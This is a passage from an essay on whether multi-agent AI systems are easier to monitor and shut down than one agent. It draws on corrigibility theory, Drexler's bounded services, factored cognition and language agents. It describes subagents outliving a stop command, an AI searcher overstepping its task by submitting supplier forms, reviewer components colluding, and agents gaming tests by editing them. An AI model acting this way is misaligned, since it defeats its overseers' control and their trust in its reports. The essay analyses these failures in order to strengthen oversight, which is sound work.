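# Are AI systems built from many communicating components easier to inspect and stop than a single agent?

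## Delegation to subagents and the argument from legibility

In a multi-agent AI system, several instances of an AI model work on a task and influence one another's work. Coding tools and research assistants often have one instance divide the job, start others to do the parts, and assemble what they return. Some safety researchers fear that each added instance is one more process that may keep running after people have tried to stop the system. Others argue that dividing the work makes a system safer, because parts that have narrow jobs and communicate in ordinary language leave people much more to read than a single model working alone. This is the argument from legibility, where *legibility* means how well a person, or a tool acting for a person, can tell from available records what a system is doing and why.

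*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent as a language model that repeatedly plans a step, acts through tools such as a web browser, and observes the outcome. It defines a system as multi-agent if two or more agents can affect each other's actions or knowledge, whether through a message, a shared folder or a structured request.

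### A research assistant, divided and undivided

Suppose a town council asks an AI research assistant whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones. One model instance, the planner, breaks the question up and starts three searchers. One looks into purchase and running costs, another into how the buses perform in cold winters, and the third into what charging would require from the local grid. Each searches the web and returns a page of findings with links. The planner sends the findings to a checker, which compares every claim with the page it cites. The planner then sends the supported claims to a writer, which drafts the report.

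This is a *decomposed system*, one that splits a task among several components that pass results or messages to one another. The planner is the *orchestrator*, the component or program that splits the task, starts the other components and combines their results. The searchers, the checker and the writer are *subagents*, model instances that another component started to do part of a task. A *hand-off* is a point where one component passes work, instructions or results to another. The bus question produces ten hand-offs if nothing needs redoing, because each of the five subagents receives one message and returns one. The *trace* is the stored record of the system's messages, reasoning text and actions. The winter searcher's part of the trace would contain the planner's instructions, the search queries, the pages opened, the findings, and the model's *chain of thought*, the text it wrote to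 itself while working.

The example simplifies a real product. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans, subagents that search in parallel, and a separate agent that matches claims to citations. Much of the work went into how the lead agent hands tasks to subagents. Each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. When the lead agent wrote only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent explored the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

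One model could also answer the council alone. Such a *monolithic agent* carries out the whole task in a single continuing process. It would search for costs, then for winter performance, then for grid demand, check its own notes and write the report. It too leaves a trace, in which a reader could find every query. But there is no hand-off, so the task does not require it to write down for a separate component, before the final report, what it has found about winter range and where the evidence came from.

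### How delegation could defeat a shutdown

A system has *shutdownability* if people can stop it, and everything it has started, when they choose to. *Subagent risk* is the risk that processes started by an AI system keep acting after people have tried to stop or correct that system. Suppose the cost searcher can't find enough prices, so it fills in suppliers' quotation forms in the council's name and starts a small process to watch an inbox for replies. An official notices and stops the planner. If the stop command reaches only the planner, the searcher keeps sending forms and the inbox process keeps answering suppliers. Reid and colleagues list this among the failures that organisations should plan for, in which someone terminates a supervising agent but its subagents continue out of sight.

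*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) described the worry in theory before the products existed. It calls an AI system corrigible if the system cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. One of the minimum conditions is that the system preserve its programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down even as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself. A corrigible agent may therefore create new agents only if they are corrigible too.

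They also show that a design meant to keep an agent from tampering with its own shutdown button can fail this condition entirely. Their model has three steps: the agent acts, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. Write *U_N* for the score the agent should pursue in normal operation and *U_S* for a score that rewards shutting down. An agent that expects more from one case than from the other has a reason to cause or prevent the press. A technique called utility indifference removes that reason by adding a correction *f* to the shutdown score, which depends on the agent's first action *a*:

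*f(a)* = E[*U_N* | no press; *a*] − E[*U_S* | press; *a*]

After a press, the agent expects E[*U_S* | press; *a*] + *f(a)*, where E is the expected value. The *U_S* terms cancel, leaving E[*U_N* | no press; *a*], which is also what it expects if nobody presses. The agent will therefore give up nothing merely to make a press more or less likely. It can still gain by making presses coincide with bad news, because its calculation counts only the outcomes in which the button stays unpressed. In one example, it builds an arm that presses the button if a coin comes up tails. Subagents pose a separate problem, because only *U_S* penalised a botched shutdown, and *U_S* no longer affects the choice of first action. Soares and colleagues imagine such an agent writing control software for the heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines obey the shutdown command takes any extra time or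 computing power, the agent will leave it out, however bad the consequences after a press. The same holds whenever it acquires hardware or starts a new process.

Current language models do not choose actions by maximising a formula of this kind, so the theorem does not predict what the council's planner will do. It does show that an agent that obeys a stop command may still create agents that do not. Later papers make the condition more exact. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) splits it into two requirements: an agent must not build subagents that nobody can shut down, and any successor must keep the shutdown behaviour. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes the condition recursive. An agent qualifies only if it shuts down on request, does not interfere with the switch, and starts only subagents that themselves meet all these requirements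 at every later step. He proposes that each new subagent inherit the parent's safety objectives unchanged. He proves that without some such restriction, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate the requirements, although checking a fixed, limited number of steps remains feasible.

A system has stopped only when all its subagents have, so adding subagents makes a complete stop less likely. If each subagent independently had a 1% chance of continuing to run after a stop command, a system with five would have about a 5% chance of leaving at least one running, and a system with fifty would have about a 40% chance. Early versions of Anthropic's research system sometimes started fifty subagents for a simple query. However, subagents that share a model and a stop mechanism will tend to fail together, so failures would be rarer than this calculation implies but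 would involve more subagents at once.

How easily a system can be stopped depends on how long its agents run as well as how many there are. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide for developers, distinguishes subagents that end once they have returned a result from "teammates" that stay alive across many assignments. If a stop command misses a subagent, it will finish soon anyway, but a missed teammate may take the next job from the queue.

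It is hard to say how often any of this happens. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classifies problems in open-source projects, including termination failure, in which execution continues after a valid stopping condition has been met. These failures suggest that stopping logic is easy to get wrong, but they involve a workflow's own finishing rules, so they are weak evidence about what happens when a person orders a halt.

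The philosophical debate about shutdown has mostly concerned a different danger, that a capable agent would resist. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) excludes the condition on subsystems from his scope and argues that the leading arguments for expecting such resistance, at least where the stakes are catastrophic, need substantial further assumptions and evidence. He may be right, but his argument doesn't apply to the council's inbox process, which keeps running because nobody connected it to the stop command, not because it resists. A system that delegates heavily has more such connections to get right.

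### The argument in numbered form

According to the argument from legibility, delegation adds processes that could fail to stop, but it also adds something that helps people stop them.

1. Dividing a task among components creates hand-offs.
2. What crosses the hand-offs is readable: each message shows what a component is doing, and the messages together show what the system is doing.
3. Someone, or some monitoring tool, reads it in time.
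4. The reader can act on it and stop everything concerned.
5. A monolithic agent of equal ability offers less of all this.

Therefore division lowers subagent risk, or at least offsets the increase that extra subagents bring.

The argument needs all of its first four premises to hold, so if one fails, the other three are not enough. For example, even a clear message from the cost searcher about quotation forms doesn't help the council if nobody reads it before the forms go out.

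Premise 2 requires agents' messages to describe their work accurately as well as be in English. OpenAI's white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* left open whether all agent reasoning, including messages between agents, should have to take place in natural language so that humans can audit it more easily. Such a rule would not ensure that a searcher that reports comparing three price lists actually compared them.

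A readable record may also go unread. Anthropic keeps full traces of its research system to diagnose failures, but to protect users' privacy, its routine monitoring covers patterns of decisions and interactions and excludes the contents of individual conversations. Premise 3 requires that the parts people or tools do examine be enough to reveal trouble before harm occurs.

On premise 4, OpenAI says in its white paper that the original user should be able to terminate every subagent an agent has started, including any that those subagents start in turn. *Sema Code* (2026) describes an engine for coding agents with a similar aim, that the user must be able to interrupt the whole tree of agents at any point. The engine's designers keep the tree shallow by not giving subagents the tool for starting more subagents.

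Premise 5 depends heavily on the words "of equal ability". On an internal test of research tasks, Anthropic found that a lead agent running Claude Opus 4, with subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Most of such a gap may come from the amount of text processed. In the company's analysis of a separate web-browsing test, that amount alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, and multi-agent systems process about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat, while single agents process about four times as much. Comparing the divided assistant with a weaker or cheaper single agent would therefore confuse how the system is organised with how much it can do. The proper comparison is with a single agent that could write an equally good report on the buses.

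On the stronger reading of the conclusion, a council that cares only about being able to stop its assistant should prefer one divided into subagents. On the weaker reading, the council need not avoid division for that reason, because the added legibility makes up for the control lost by adding subagents.

### Inspecting, interrupting and auditing

Discussions of oversight often fail to distinguish three abilities. *Inspecting* is finding out what a system is doing while it runs, as when a council official reads the cost searcher's trace and sees a half-completed quotation form. *Interrupting* is stopping all or part of the system, for example by halting the searcher and its inbox process. *Auditing* is establishing afterwards what the system did and why. If a supplier's invoice arrives a month later, the council would do this by working out which component placed the order and on what instruction.

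Any of these can exist without the others. An official can cut the power to a machine without understanding anything that runs on it. In the research system that Anthropic describes, the lead agent waits for each batch of subagents to finish and cannot steer them in the meantime, so it could not correct a fault that showed up in a subagent's trace halfway through. A log that nobody reads until the work is over supports only an audit.

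A companion report on agentic risk in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) similarly has separate principles for interruptibility, auditability and legibility. Auditability concerns whether people can reconstruct an agent's actions, and legibility concerns whether they can understand them. Interruptibility covers stopping, pausing, redirecting and reversing, by means the agent cannot tamper with. The report cites the European Union's AI Act, which requires that human overseers be able to interrupt high-risk systems through a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

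It is not obvious what should happen after someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent that has started constructing a building should halt its machinery at once, which could endanger people nearby, or take down what it has built, which would keep parts of the agent running for days. A milder version of the problem arises with the council's assistant, because halting the cost searcher does not withdraw the forms it has already sent.

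Premise 3 depends on the ability to inspect the system, and premise 4 on the ability to interrupt it. Auditing depends on the second half of premise 2, that the messages together show what the system did. Because an audit comes too late to stop the run it examines, it can lower subagent risk only in later runs, and only if people use what they learn to change the system.

Support for the premises comes first, from Eric Drexler's report on AI services (mainly premises 1 and 3) and from work on language agents, which reason in text (premises 2 and 5). The sceptics' case then tests premises 1 and 5, since it concerns whether systems will stay divided when integration has advantages. Two questions test premise 2, namely whether the messages show what the components are doing and whether the whole system can be reconstructed from its records. The growing number of agents tests premise 3, and the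 practicalities of stopping a readable system test premise 4.

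## Drexler's case for bounded services with monitored boundaries

Much early work on AI risk pictured a single very capable agent that plans, acts and improves itself while people try to control it from outside. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed an alternative he called *comprehensive AI services*. A service is a task, such as translating a page or designing a bridge, that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Each task has a definite scope and must finish within limits of time and cost. The collection of services becomes comprehensive once it includes the service of developing new ones, because it can then supply whatever is missing. Drexler treats "comprehensive" as equivalent to the "general" in artificial general intelligence, so he isn't proposing weaker AI.

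Drexler expects AI to take the form of bounded services mostly for ordinary engineering reasons. Developers build a car that talks to its passengers by combining vision, planning and speech components, not by cutting up one universal system. Knowledge divides in a similar way. Organic chemistry and financial management overlap so little that merging their daily work would gain almost nothing. A single black box that did both would need the same divisions internally, but nobody could see them.

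If Drexler is right, premise 1 of the argument from legibility needs little further support, but one of his examples also counts partly against it. In a Google translation system, a managing component sent fragments of sentences to a few of several thousand small networks. The networks all had the same design and came to specialise during training, although nobody had assigned them specialities. However, they specialised in peculiar features of grammar and meaning, and they did so inside one trained system. Parts of a single system can evidently divide the work without producing a hand-off that a person could inspect.

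### Opaque parts, visible connections

Drexler grants that deep learning produces opaque components and thinks it unwise to assume this will change. He instead defends *functional transparency*, which means knowing what each component is for and what passes between components, without knowing how any component works inside. A council official may only need to know that the winter searcher's job is to find information on battery range in cold weather, that it received nothing about the council's finances, and that it called a search engine forty times. The official doesn't need to understand how the searcher's network represents frost.

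This version of the argument does not depend on natural language. The controls apply to what enters a component, what leaves it and which other services it calls, and Drexler says they hold whether the component is a neural network or an ordinary program. If the searchers returned strings of numbers instead of prose, most of his controls would still work, while an argument that relied on people reading the messages would fail. Legibility, as defined earlier, includes both what a system is doing and why, but these controls reveal much more about the first.

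### Controls at component boundaries

The most basic control is over what information a component receives. Information absent from a system's inputs, both in training and in use, will also be absent from its outputs. Drexler admits that a system can infer some things it was not given, but only so much, since no system could infer a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. Limiting inputs also works across a chain of components, because a component cannot pass on information it does not have, however the components encode their messages.

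Information theory has a matching result, the data-processing inequality. Let *S* be the highest price the council is willing to pay, *X* everything the cost searcher has received, and *Y* everything it sends out. If *S* can affect *Y* only through *X*, then

*I(S; Y)* ≤ *I(S; X)*

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If *X* reveals nothing about the council's limit, then neither does *Y*, whether the searcher writes in plain English or hides a code in its punctuation. So if the planner withholds the limit, the searcher can't leak it to a supplier. The condition is demanding, though, because *X* includes the training data and every web page the searcher opens. If the council published its transport budget in March, the searcher may simply find it.

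Withholding information can also restrict actions, because some actions require a password. Without the login for the council's purchasing account, the cost searcher can't place an order. But the quotation forms required only the council's name and address, which are public, so withholding information would not have stopped the searcher from submitting them. Stopping that requires restricting its tools, for example by letting it fetch web pages but not submit anything to them.

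Drexler also argues that if developers optimise a component to do one job with little time and computing power, it will have no room for abilities the job does not need. He adds that if they train it with easy access to an efficient outside tool, the pressure to save time and computing power will discourage it from developing an equivalent ability of its own. If the cost searcher learned its work with a separate calculator for fuel and maintenance, for example, its sums would appear in the trace as calls to the calculator, which an official could check.

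Another control is to separate performing tasks from learning. Unlike people, who learn as they work, an AI system can perform a task without changing. Developers can pool the experience of many copies, train an improved version centrally, test it, and only then replace the copies in use. A fixed winter searcher would begin each question as the same program that passed last month's tests, carrying nothing over from the council's previous question. This protection fails if anything persists after the task ends, such as a shared folder of notes or the process that watches the inbox.

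Fixed components with narrow jobs are also easier to test alone. The council could take two hundred claims with their cited pages, alter half the pages so that they no longer support the claims, and count how many mismatches the checker misses. This test is harder to run cleanly on a single agent that checks its own notes partway through a longer job. Drexler adds that an agent with the same ability but wider goals might have incentives to deceive, which would make a good score hard to interpret.

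For inspecting a system while it runs, his most distinctive proposal is to watch which services it uses. He pictures a space in which similar services lie close together. In practice, each task and each service would be a long list of numbers, or vector, and software could match a task *q* to a service *k* by their cosine similarity:

cos(*q*, *k*) = (*q* · *k*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*k*‖)

The value is near 1 for vectors that point the same way and near 0 for most unrelated pairs. Alibaba was already using fast searches for neighbouring vectors to recommend products from a catalogue of billions. As a system works, the services it calls form a pattern in this space. Drexler writes that it would be unremarkable for a system that organises food production to call services for preparing and delivering food, but calls to services for synthesising neurotoxins to deliver in food might trigger a warning. This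 monitoring would not require anyone to read the system's messages or understand how it represents a meal.

The cost searcher would usually just run searches and download pages. Requests to submit a form, open a mailbox or schedule a recurring process would be well outside that pattern, so a simple program could hold them until an official approved. This supports premise 3, since software can compare requests with the usual pattern far faster than people can read traces. But the check works only if the services are narrow. If the searcher has one all-purpose tool, such as a command line that will run any code, the list of services it calls reveals almost nothing about what it is doing.

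When components exchange numbers, Drexler suggests training another network to look for a particular kind of content in those numbers. If that network can recover suppliers' names from the grid searcher's output, the output contains the names. A failure to recover them is weaker evidence that they are absent. Drexler limits the method to representations that are not adversarially opaque.

### Checks among components, and the problem of collusion

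Developers of complex systems already ask for competing proposals and independent reviews, and they set teams to attack their designs. Drexler wants AI components to compete with, review and attack one another's proposals in the same way. A common objection is that highly capable systems would collude, with reviewers approving deception they should have caught. Drexler lists conditions that make collusion fragile and argues that good engineering tends to produce them anyway. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) revises the list and adds restricted communication. The council's assistant meets some of the conditions better than others.

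| Condition that makes collusion fragile | The council's assistant |
|---|---|
| Many actors | Six model instances, but only one checker |
| Collusion fails unless everyone joins | No: if the checker joins in, nobody else compares claims with sources |
| Actors with different histories and opposed aims | Weak if all six instances run on one model |
| Few channels of communication | Strong, since every message passes through the planner |
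| One-off decisions that other components mostly cannot observe | Fairly strong if each run starts afresh |
| Little shared knowledge of the circumstances | Mixed: instructions differ, but training may be the same |

One serious weakness is that checkers may share blind spots. Suppose each checker has a 30% chance of missing an invented price. Three checkers that err independently would all miss it about 3% of the time (0.3³ = 0.027), but three with the same blind spot would all miss it 30% of the time, even without colluding.

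Drexler argues that the conditions would hold even for systems that could infer one another's existence, because they would also infer that some of the others were different and had reason to expose a deception. In a later exchange, he added that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among people, and that developers can deliberately make AI systems diverse. These arguments draw on game theory and human institutions, not experimental results. They are persuasive about diversity but less so about numbers alone, because fifty copies of one model may behave more like one actor than fifty.

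### When every component is a general model

A month after Drexler's report appeared, OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a critique written more than four years later, argues that the report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. According to the critique, the report gave the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler (2023) acknowledges that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services.

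All six components of the council's assistant could now run on one general model, so each would start with a good deal of knowledge about procurement, chemistry and how to write a persuasive email. This weakens some of Drexler's controls more than others.

Withholding information still works for particular facts, such as the council's price limit or a password, but not for general knowledge that was already in the training data. General models weaken the argument from economy most. In 2019 Drexler expected a translation system to lack any ability to guide a vehicle, but a general model told to translate keeps its other abilities. Developers do have reasons to make models smaller and cheaper, but reusing a general model is so easy that they have much less reason to strip it down for each job.

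Watching service use also becomes less revealing. In the neurotoxin example, a food planner built on a general model might work out how to make a toxin without calling any chemistry service, so monitoring would detect nothing. The planner would still need tools to order the ingredients or send someone instructions. Monitoring can therefore still catch actions, but it can no longer be relied on to reveal what a component is considering, the kind of "mind reading" Drexler had hoped for.

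Testing a component alone still measures how well it does its job, but reveals little about what else it might do after an unusual message. The separation between learning and performance is easier to defend. Drexler argues that language models reinforce it, because they can learn without acting and act without learning. However, a long trace can change what a fixed model does later in the same run. To the objection that checkers may not be independent, he replies that developers can diversify models through training, fine-tuning and prompts. A new prompt alone seems unlikely to remove a blind spot that comes from shared training, though only experiments could show how much it helps.

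Drexler had already given a more general reply in 2019, that broad knowledge is compatible with a bounded task. Good translation requires knowledge of sport, history, chemistry and human motives, and Google's translation systems learned from tens of millions of sentence pairs. However broad its knowledge, such a system takes in one piece of text and returns another. Nobody had to define translation formally, because the training data, the scoring and the limits on computing power determined the task. He expected developers to divide expertise among modules, with soft boundaries, for efficiency rather than to restrict any module's knowledge. By 2023, Drexler had shortened the point to "Generality facilitates specialization."

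The reply answers the worry about knowledge, but translation is an unusually favourable case because a translator only produces text, and someone else decides what to do with it. Its knowledge of chemistry therefore matters less than the cost searcher's knowledge of how to approach suppliers, which the searcher could act on through the web. Drexler left open how many tasks resemble translation. He later called the use of prompts and fine-tuning to keep models to a task "flawed, but bounded", and the searcher is bounded largely by the tools it has been given.

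Drexler has conceded more on whether developers will prefer services to agents. In 2019 he argued that general agents offered no compelling value and would be more complex to build. He now thinks that language models significantly, though not decisively, weaken the complexity argument, and that developers will probably build general agents despite their reduced value. He also warns that models able to imitate many human personas could easily act as the worst kinds of agent. Sceptics such as Nate Soares go further and expect that if a system is divided into services capable enough to matter, one of them will contain a full agent.

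### Limits that Drexler accepts

Drexler doesn't claim that dividing a system into narrow components makes it safe. Stable, well-optimised parts can combine into systems that behave badly in unexpected ways. Suppose the council's planner repeats any search that returns an incomplete table, and the cost searcher requests a quotation wherever a price is missing. Each rule is sensible, and each search ends on time. But suppliers take days to reply, so the table stays incomplete, the planner starts another search, and the suppliers receive another round of requests. Neither component has an open-ended goal, and testing them separately would not reveal the loop.

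Drexler expects developers to notice such configurations and avoid them, partly because smaller failures usually come before large ones. He thinks this problem is easier than confining a self-modifying agent that may be working against its operators. That is plausible, but he is comparing it with the most dangerous kind of monolithic agent. The council's alternative is an ordinary single assistant, which has its own faults but cannot get into a loop between planner and searcher.

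Drexler also sees no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents. A program that files suppliers' replies is a service. If the council also lets it answer the replies, keep notes between messages and negotiate better prices, it becomes something like an agent pursuing a goal over time, although no single change made it one. People could also use advanced services to build a dangerous agent deliberately, which Drexler thinks is likely unless others actively prevent it. He offers his controls as options to try as experience accumulates, and doesn't claim that any of them will be necessary or sufficient.

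### From specialised services to open agency

If one general model can do every job, the boundaries between components have to come from how the work is divided. In 2023 Drexler developed this idea under the names *role architecture* and *open agency*. A role architecture gives models defined parts in a larger task, and an open agency applies the pattern to consequential work such as building a factory or developing a drug. Some models propose plans, others criticise and compare them, task-focused agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, and separate monitors help people revise it. Drexler specifies the roles and their relationships but leaves open which systems fill them. In his words, "division of labor does not imply division of competence", so the same large model could fill every role.

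For the bus question, one instance might draft four research plans and another might look for weaknesses in them. An official would then choose one, and each searcher would receive its part of the plan with a time limit and a budget. The official no longer has to follow every exchange among the models, but the plan has to exist outside the model that wrote it, in a form that other components can carry out. Drexler adds that people may also be able to read it, with caveats, and that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. Readable language therefore still matters to the argument, mainly when a person makes a decision.

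Approving the plan wouldn't have prevented the searcher from using the quotation forms, because "Find out what electric buses cost" is a reasonable line in a plan, and the searcher turned to the forms only when it couldn't find enough prices. An open agency therefore still needs controls on what each agent can do while carrying out its part. The time limit helps more directly with subagent risk. A searcher given twenty minutes will stop when the time is up, even if an official's command never reaches it, provided that the limit is enforced from outside and covers anything the searcher has started.

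Drexler's more recent writing keeps this structure. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* divides large tasks into proposing, choosing, executing and overseeing, with people making the choices on AI advice. *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) points to the spread of products in which some models direct specialised agents, and argues that being a generalist is becoming a specialised role. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) similarly argues for orchestrating expert models instead of relying on costly generalists, and claims that selecting the model improves transparency and control. Selection alone gives only limited functional transparency, because an official would learn that a finance model had handled the cost question, but not that it had contacted suppliers.

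Drexler dismisses the problem of correction too quickly. He writes that sensible plans always include provision for revising them, so corrigibility is "inherent, not a challenge". But revising a plan changes only what the agents will do next, and an inbox process started under the old plan could keep running.

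## The case for splitting reasoning into readable steps

Most of Drexler's controls would work even if components exchanged numbers instead of words, but another line of research depends on readable text. Its proponents hold that if a system reasons in small written steps, people can judge how it reached an answer even when they can't judge the answer itself. This supports two premises of the argument from legibility: premise 2, that what components pass to each other is readable, and premise 5, that a monolithic agent offers less.

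### Factored cognition and the supervision of process

*Factored cognition* means solving a hard problem by splitting it into small, mostly independent questions that someone can answer and check one at a time. *Factored Cognition*, a primer from the non-profit research lab Ought, uses the term *recipe* for a program that describes how to split a task. The independence requirement is demanding because someone should be able to solve a piece of a physics problem without ever having seen the original problem. A person designing the steering in a car factory, by contrast, knows that the product is a car.

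In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought sketched a step-by-step procedure for answering whether iron supplements would help or harm the person asking. It first clarifies what kind of iron and what benefit the person has in mind, and how they will decide. It then searches for papers and checks each one against the same criteria, keeping only studies that address the question in people like the one asking, are randomised trials or meta-analyses of such trials, and have an acceptable risk of bias. The last step summarises the remaining studies or, if there are none, relaxes the question and searches again.

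Suppose a tired runner with low iron stores asks whether iron supplements would help, and the search finds five papers. The recipe excludes three of them because one studied toddlers, one only surveyed people who already took supplements, and one was a trial that lost half its participants. The two remaining trials found a slight reduction in tiredness, so the answer is that supplements might help a little. A reader who distrusts this answer can open the trial that lost half its participants and judge whether excluding it was right, without being an expert on fatigue. Someone who wants to train a model to do the work can also collect human examples of each step, because each step takes a person only minutes.

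Stuhlmüller and Byun call this supervising *process*. Trainers reward a step because it is the right thing to do at that point. Supervising *outcomes* means adjusting the parts according to how well the final result scores. Its purest form is *end-to-end training*, which adjusts a whole system to improve its final results without separately supervising the intermediate steps. Engineers relied on process when they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them.

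One reason to judge a system by its process rather than its outcomes is that the outcomes are often known too late. The council may not know for fifteen years whether its electric buses were a good purchase, but it can judge today whether the winter searcher looked in sensible places. A system can also learn to game any measure of outcomes. If developers train the assistant to write reports that councillors rate highly, it may learn to praise whatever plan the councillors already favour. Stuhlmüller and Byun worry that far more capable systems would raise their scores by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions.

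A system can be divided into named parts without being process-based. MuZero, a DeepMind system that plays Go, chess and shogi, has three networks, one of which takes a state and a move and returns the "next state". Because training adjusted all three together to maximise reward, that "next state" need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. The messages in the council's assistant could lose their meaning too if developers trained the planner and searchers jointly on ratings of the final report. Whether a hand-off is informative therefore depends partly on how developers trained the components on either side, which a diagram of the system doesn't show.

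Most real systems fall between process-based and outcome-based. Stuhlmüller and Byun put Drexler's services in the middle, because each service has a clear role but may have learned to fill it from outcomes alone. They concede that end-to-end training can almost always improve a system on any single measure, and that it replaced more structured designs in computer vision and language processing. They hope that a process-based system could protect itself by having one component reject any change that would blur the others' roles. However, they admit that this protection looks like it would apply much more narrowly than the pull towards outcomes, and that pull is central to the sceptics' case.

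### Experiments with people

Factored cognition assumes that hard problems can still be solved when they are split up, and researchers working with Ought first tested this with people. Between September and November 2018, 103 programmers played a relay game on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require both insight and code. Each player had ten minutes with the problem and the notes and code so far, then handed over to someone new. The organisers thought that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay players spent 48 hours on 40 problems, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and solved four.

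The comparison was not rigorous, because the players were inexperienced at the game and many chains were short. The organisers concluded only that relay was probably less efficient for such players. One player recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. Turns went best when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The longest chain, with 41 players, failed, probably because one wrong line of code stayed in place to the end, even though everyone who took a turn could see it.

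The relay is weak evidence about whether language models can divide work, because a model can read ten pages in seconds. It is better evidence about the people who supervise them. Much like a relay player, an official who opens the council assistant's trace halfway through a run has a full record but too little time to understand it.

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes a later experiment in which people checked reasoning instead of producing it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, meaning the expert was at least 90% sure either way. The expert then built a small tree of arguments for the claim, whether or not it was true, with subclaims supporting the claim and quotations from the review supporting each subclaim. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

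The judges had not read the review. Each saw one step without the others and estimated how likely that step was to hold. At least four judges rated each step, and a claim passed only if all its steps passed. In the shallower version, the claim rested directly on quotations.

| What the judges evaluated | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
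| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

Judges who saw only the claim were guessing. They were right on 20 of 51 when they had to choose between true and false. The arguments helped. In the last row, judges who saw only fragments accepted one false claim, but they also rejected most of the true ones.

These figures are flattering, however. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the results depended on how Ought combined their ratings and where it set the pass mark, and it chose both after seeing the data. With another setting, only 60% of the accepted claims were true. Ought's own staff also wrote the arguments, knowing what the experiment was for. Ought found no clear difference between the shallow and deeper trees. The experiment shows that checking steps separately can work to some extent, but not that adding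 steps improves the results.

The judges' mistakes bear more directly on legibility. Ought looked more closely at nine false claims that had passed and found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it had spread, but the reviewer was glad because of its artistic treatment of history. The rules allowed the second expert to respond only with quotations, so the expert could not point out the missing evidence.

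Another kind of mistake arose even when a judge reasoned well. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats". Read alone, those words suggest teenagers. The rest of the review made clear that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate. Ought expresses the problem in probabilities, where *S* is the claim, *q* the quotation and *t* the whole text:

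P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

The quotation is genuine and the judge draws a sensible but wrong conclusion from it. The council's checker could make the same mistake if it received a claim about battery range and one supporting sentence, but not the later paragraph explaining that the figure applied only to buses with diesel heaters. Giving the checker the whole page would help, but it would make the step larger.

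### Agents that reason in words

By 2023, programs such as AutoGPT were calling language models repeatedly to plan and carry out tasks. That year, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, argued that such agents are an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. People can understand both the tasks their parts do and the interfaces that connect those parts. He gave four reasons for his view.

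Christiano argued that an agent that reasons in readable steps can take steps that a person who understood the goal would rate highly. The model's sense of what people would accept then influences every step, and nobody has to reduce the goal to a measurable score that the agent could game. He also expected such agents to reach any given level of ability with weaker individual models. He thought a model is more likely to learn to deceive its trainers when it is more complex and when they optimise more of the system end to end. Using simpler models connected by interfaces that people designed should therefore make deception less likely. Splitting complicated tasks into simpler ones also makes it easier to tell what the whole system is doing and why, and gives people more places to intervene. He saw such agents as the most plausible way to build trusted systems of superhuman ability out of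 models that are individually less capable than people.

His conclusion has the same form as premise 5. He thought that, at a fixed level of capability, people are safer the more they rely on agents built from language models and the less they rely on larger models. He was more ambivalent about speeding up progress on agents, because success would attract investment to AI in general.

Only the third reason is directly about legibility, so the others need separate support. Recent evidence weakens the first. Christiano thought that agents might reach human-level usefulness before any serious gaming of scores appeared. But *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) reports that in even slightly misconfigured training environments for software engineering, AI systems often find ways to cheat, such as editing the tests so that they always pass. The third reason is compatible with this evidence, since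 an edit to a test file is easy to see in a trace. It also becomes more important, because people can no longer assume that they would approve of each step.

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made a related argument in 2023 and put numbers on it. Their *language agents* combine a language model with files that record the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary sentences. The surrounding program feeds these sentences to the model, which writes the next plan. In Smallville, a simulated town that other researchers had built, a language agent called Sam Moore began the day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it persuading neighbours to vote for him. An observer could have found the goal and the plan in Sam's files.

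Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim two main advantages for this design. The first is that language agents are easier to instruct. In one experiment, a conventionally trained agent learned to open chests with keys, then collected keys for their own sake when there were more keys than chests. A designer could tell a language agent what the keys were for. The second is that language agents are easier to catch if they plan to seize power, because a person can read their plans and disable them. Even an AI less capable than the agent might be able to do the reading. Checking plans this way depends on *faithfulness*, the degree to which a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its output, which researchers have since measured.

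### How much of the reduction comes from legibility?

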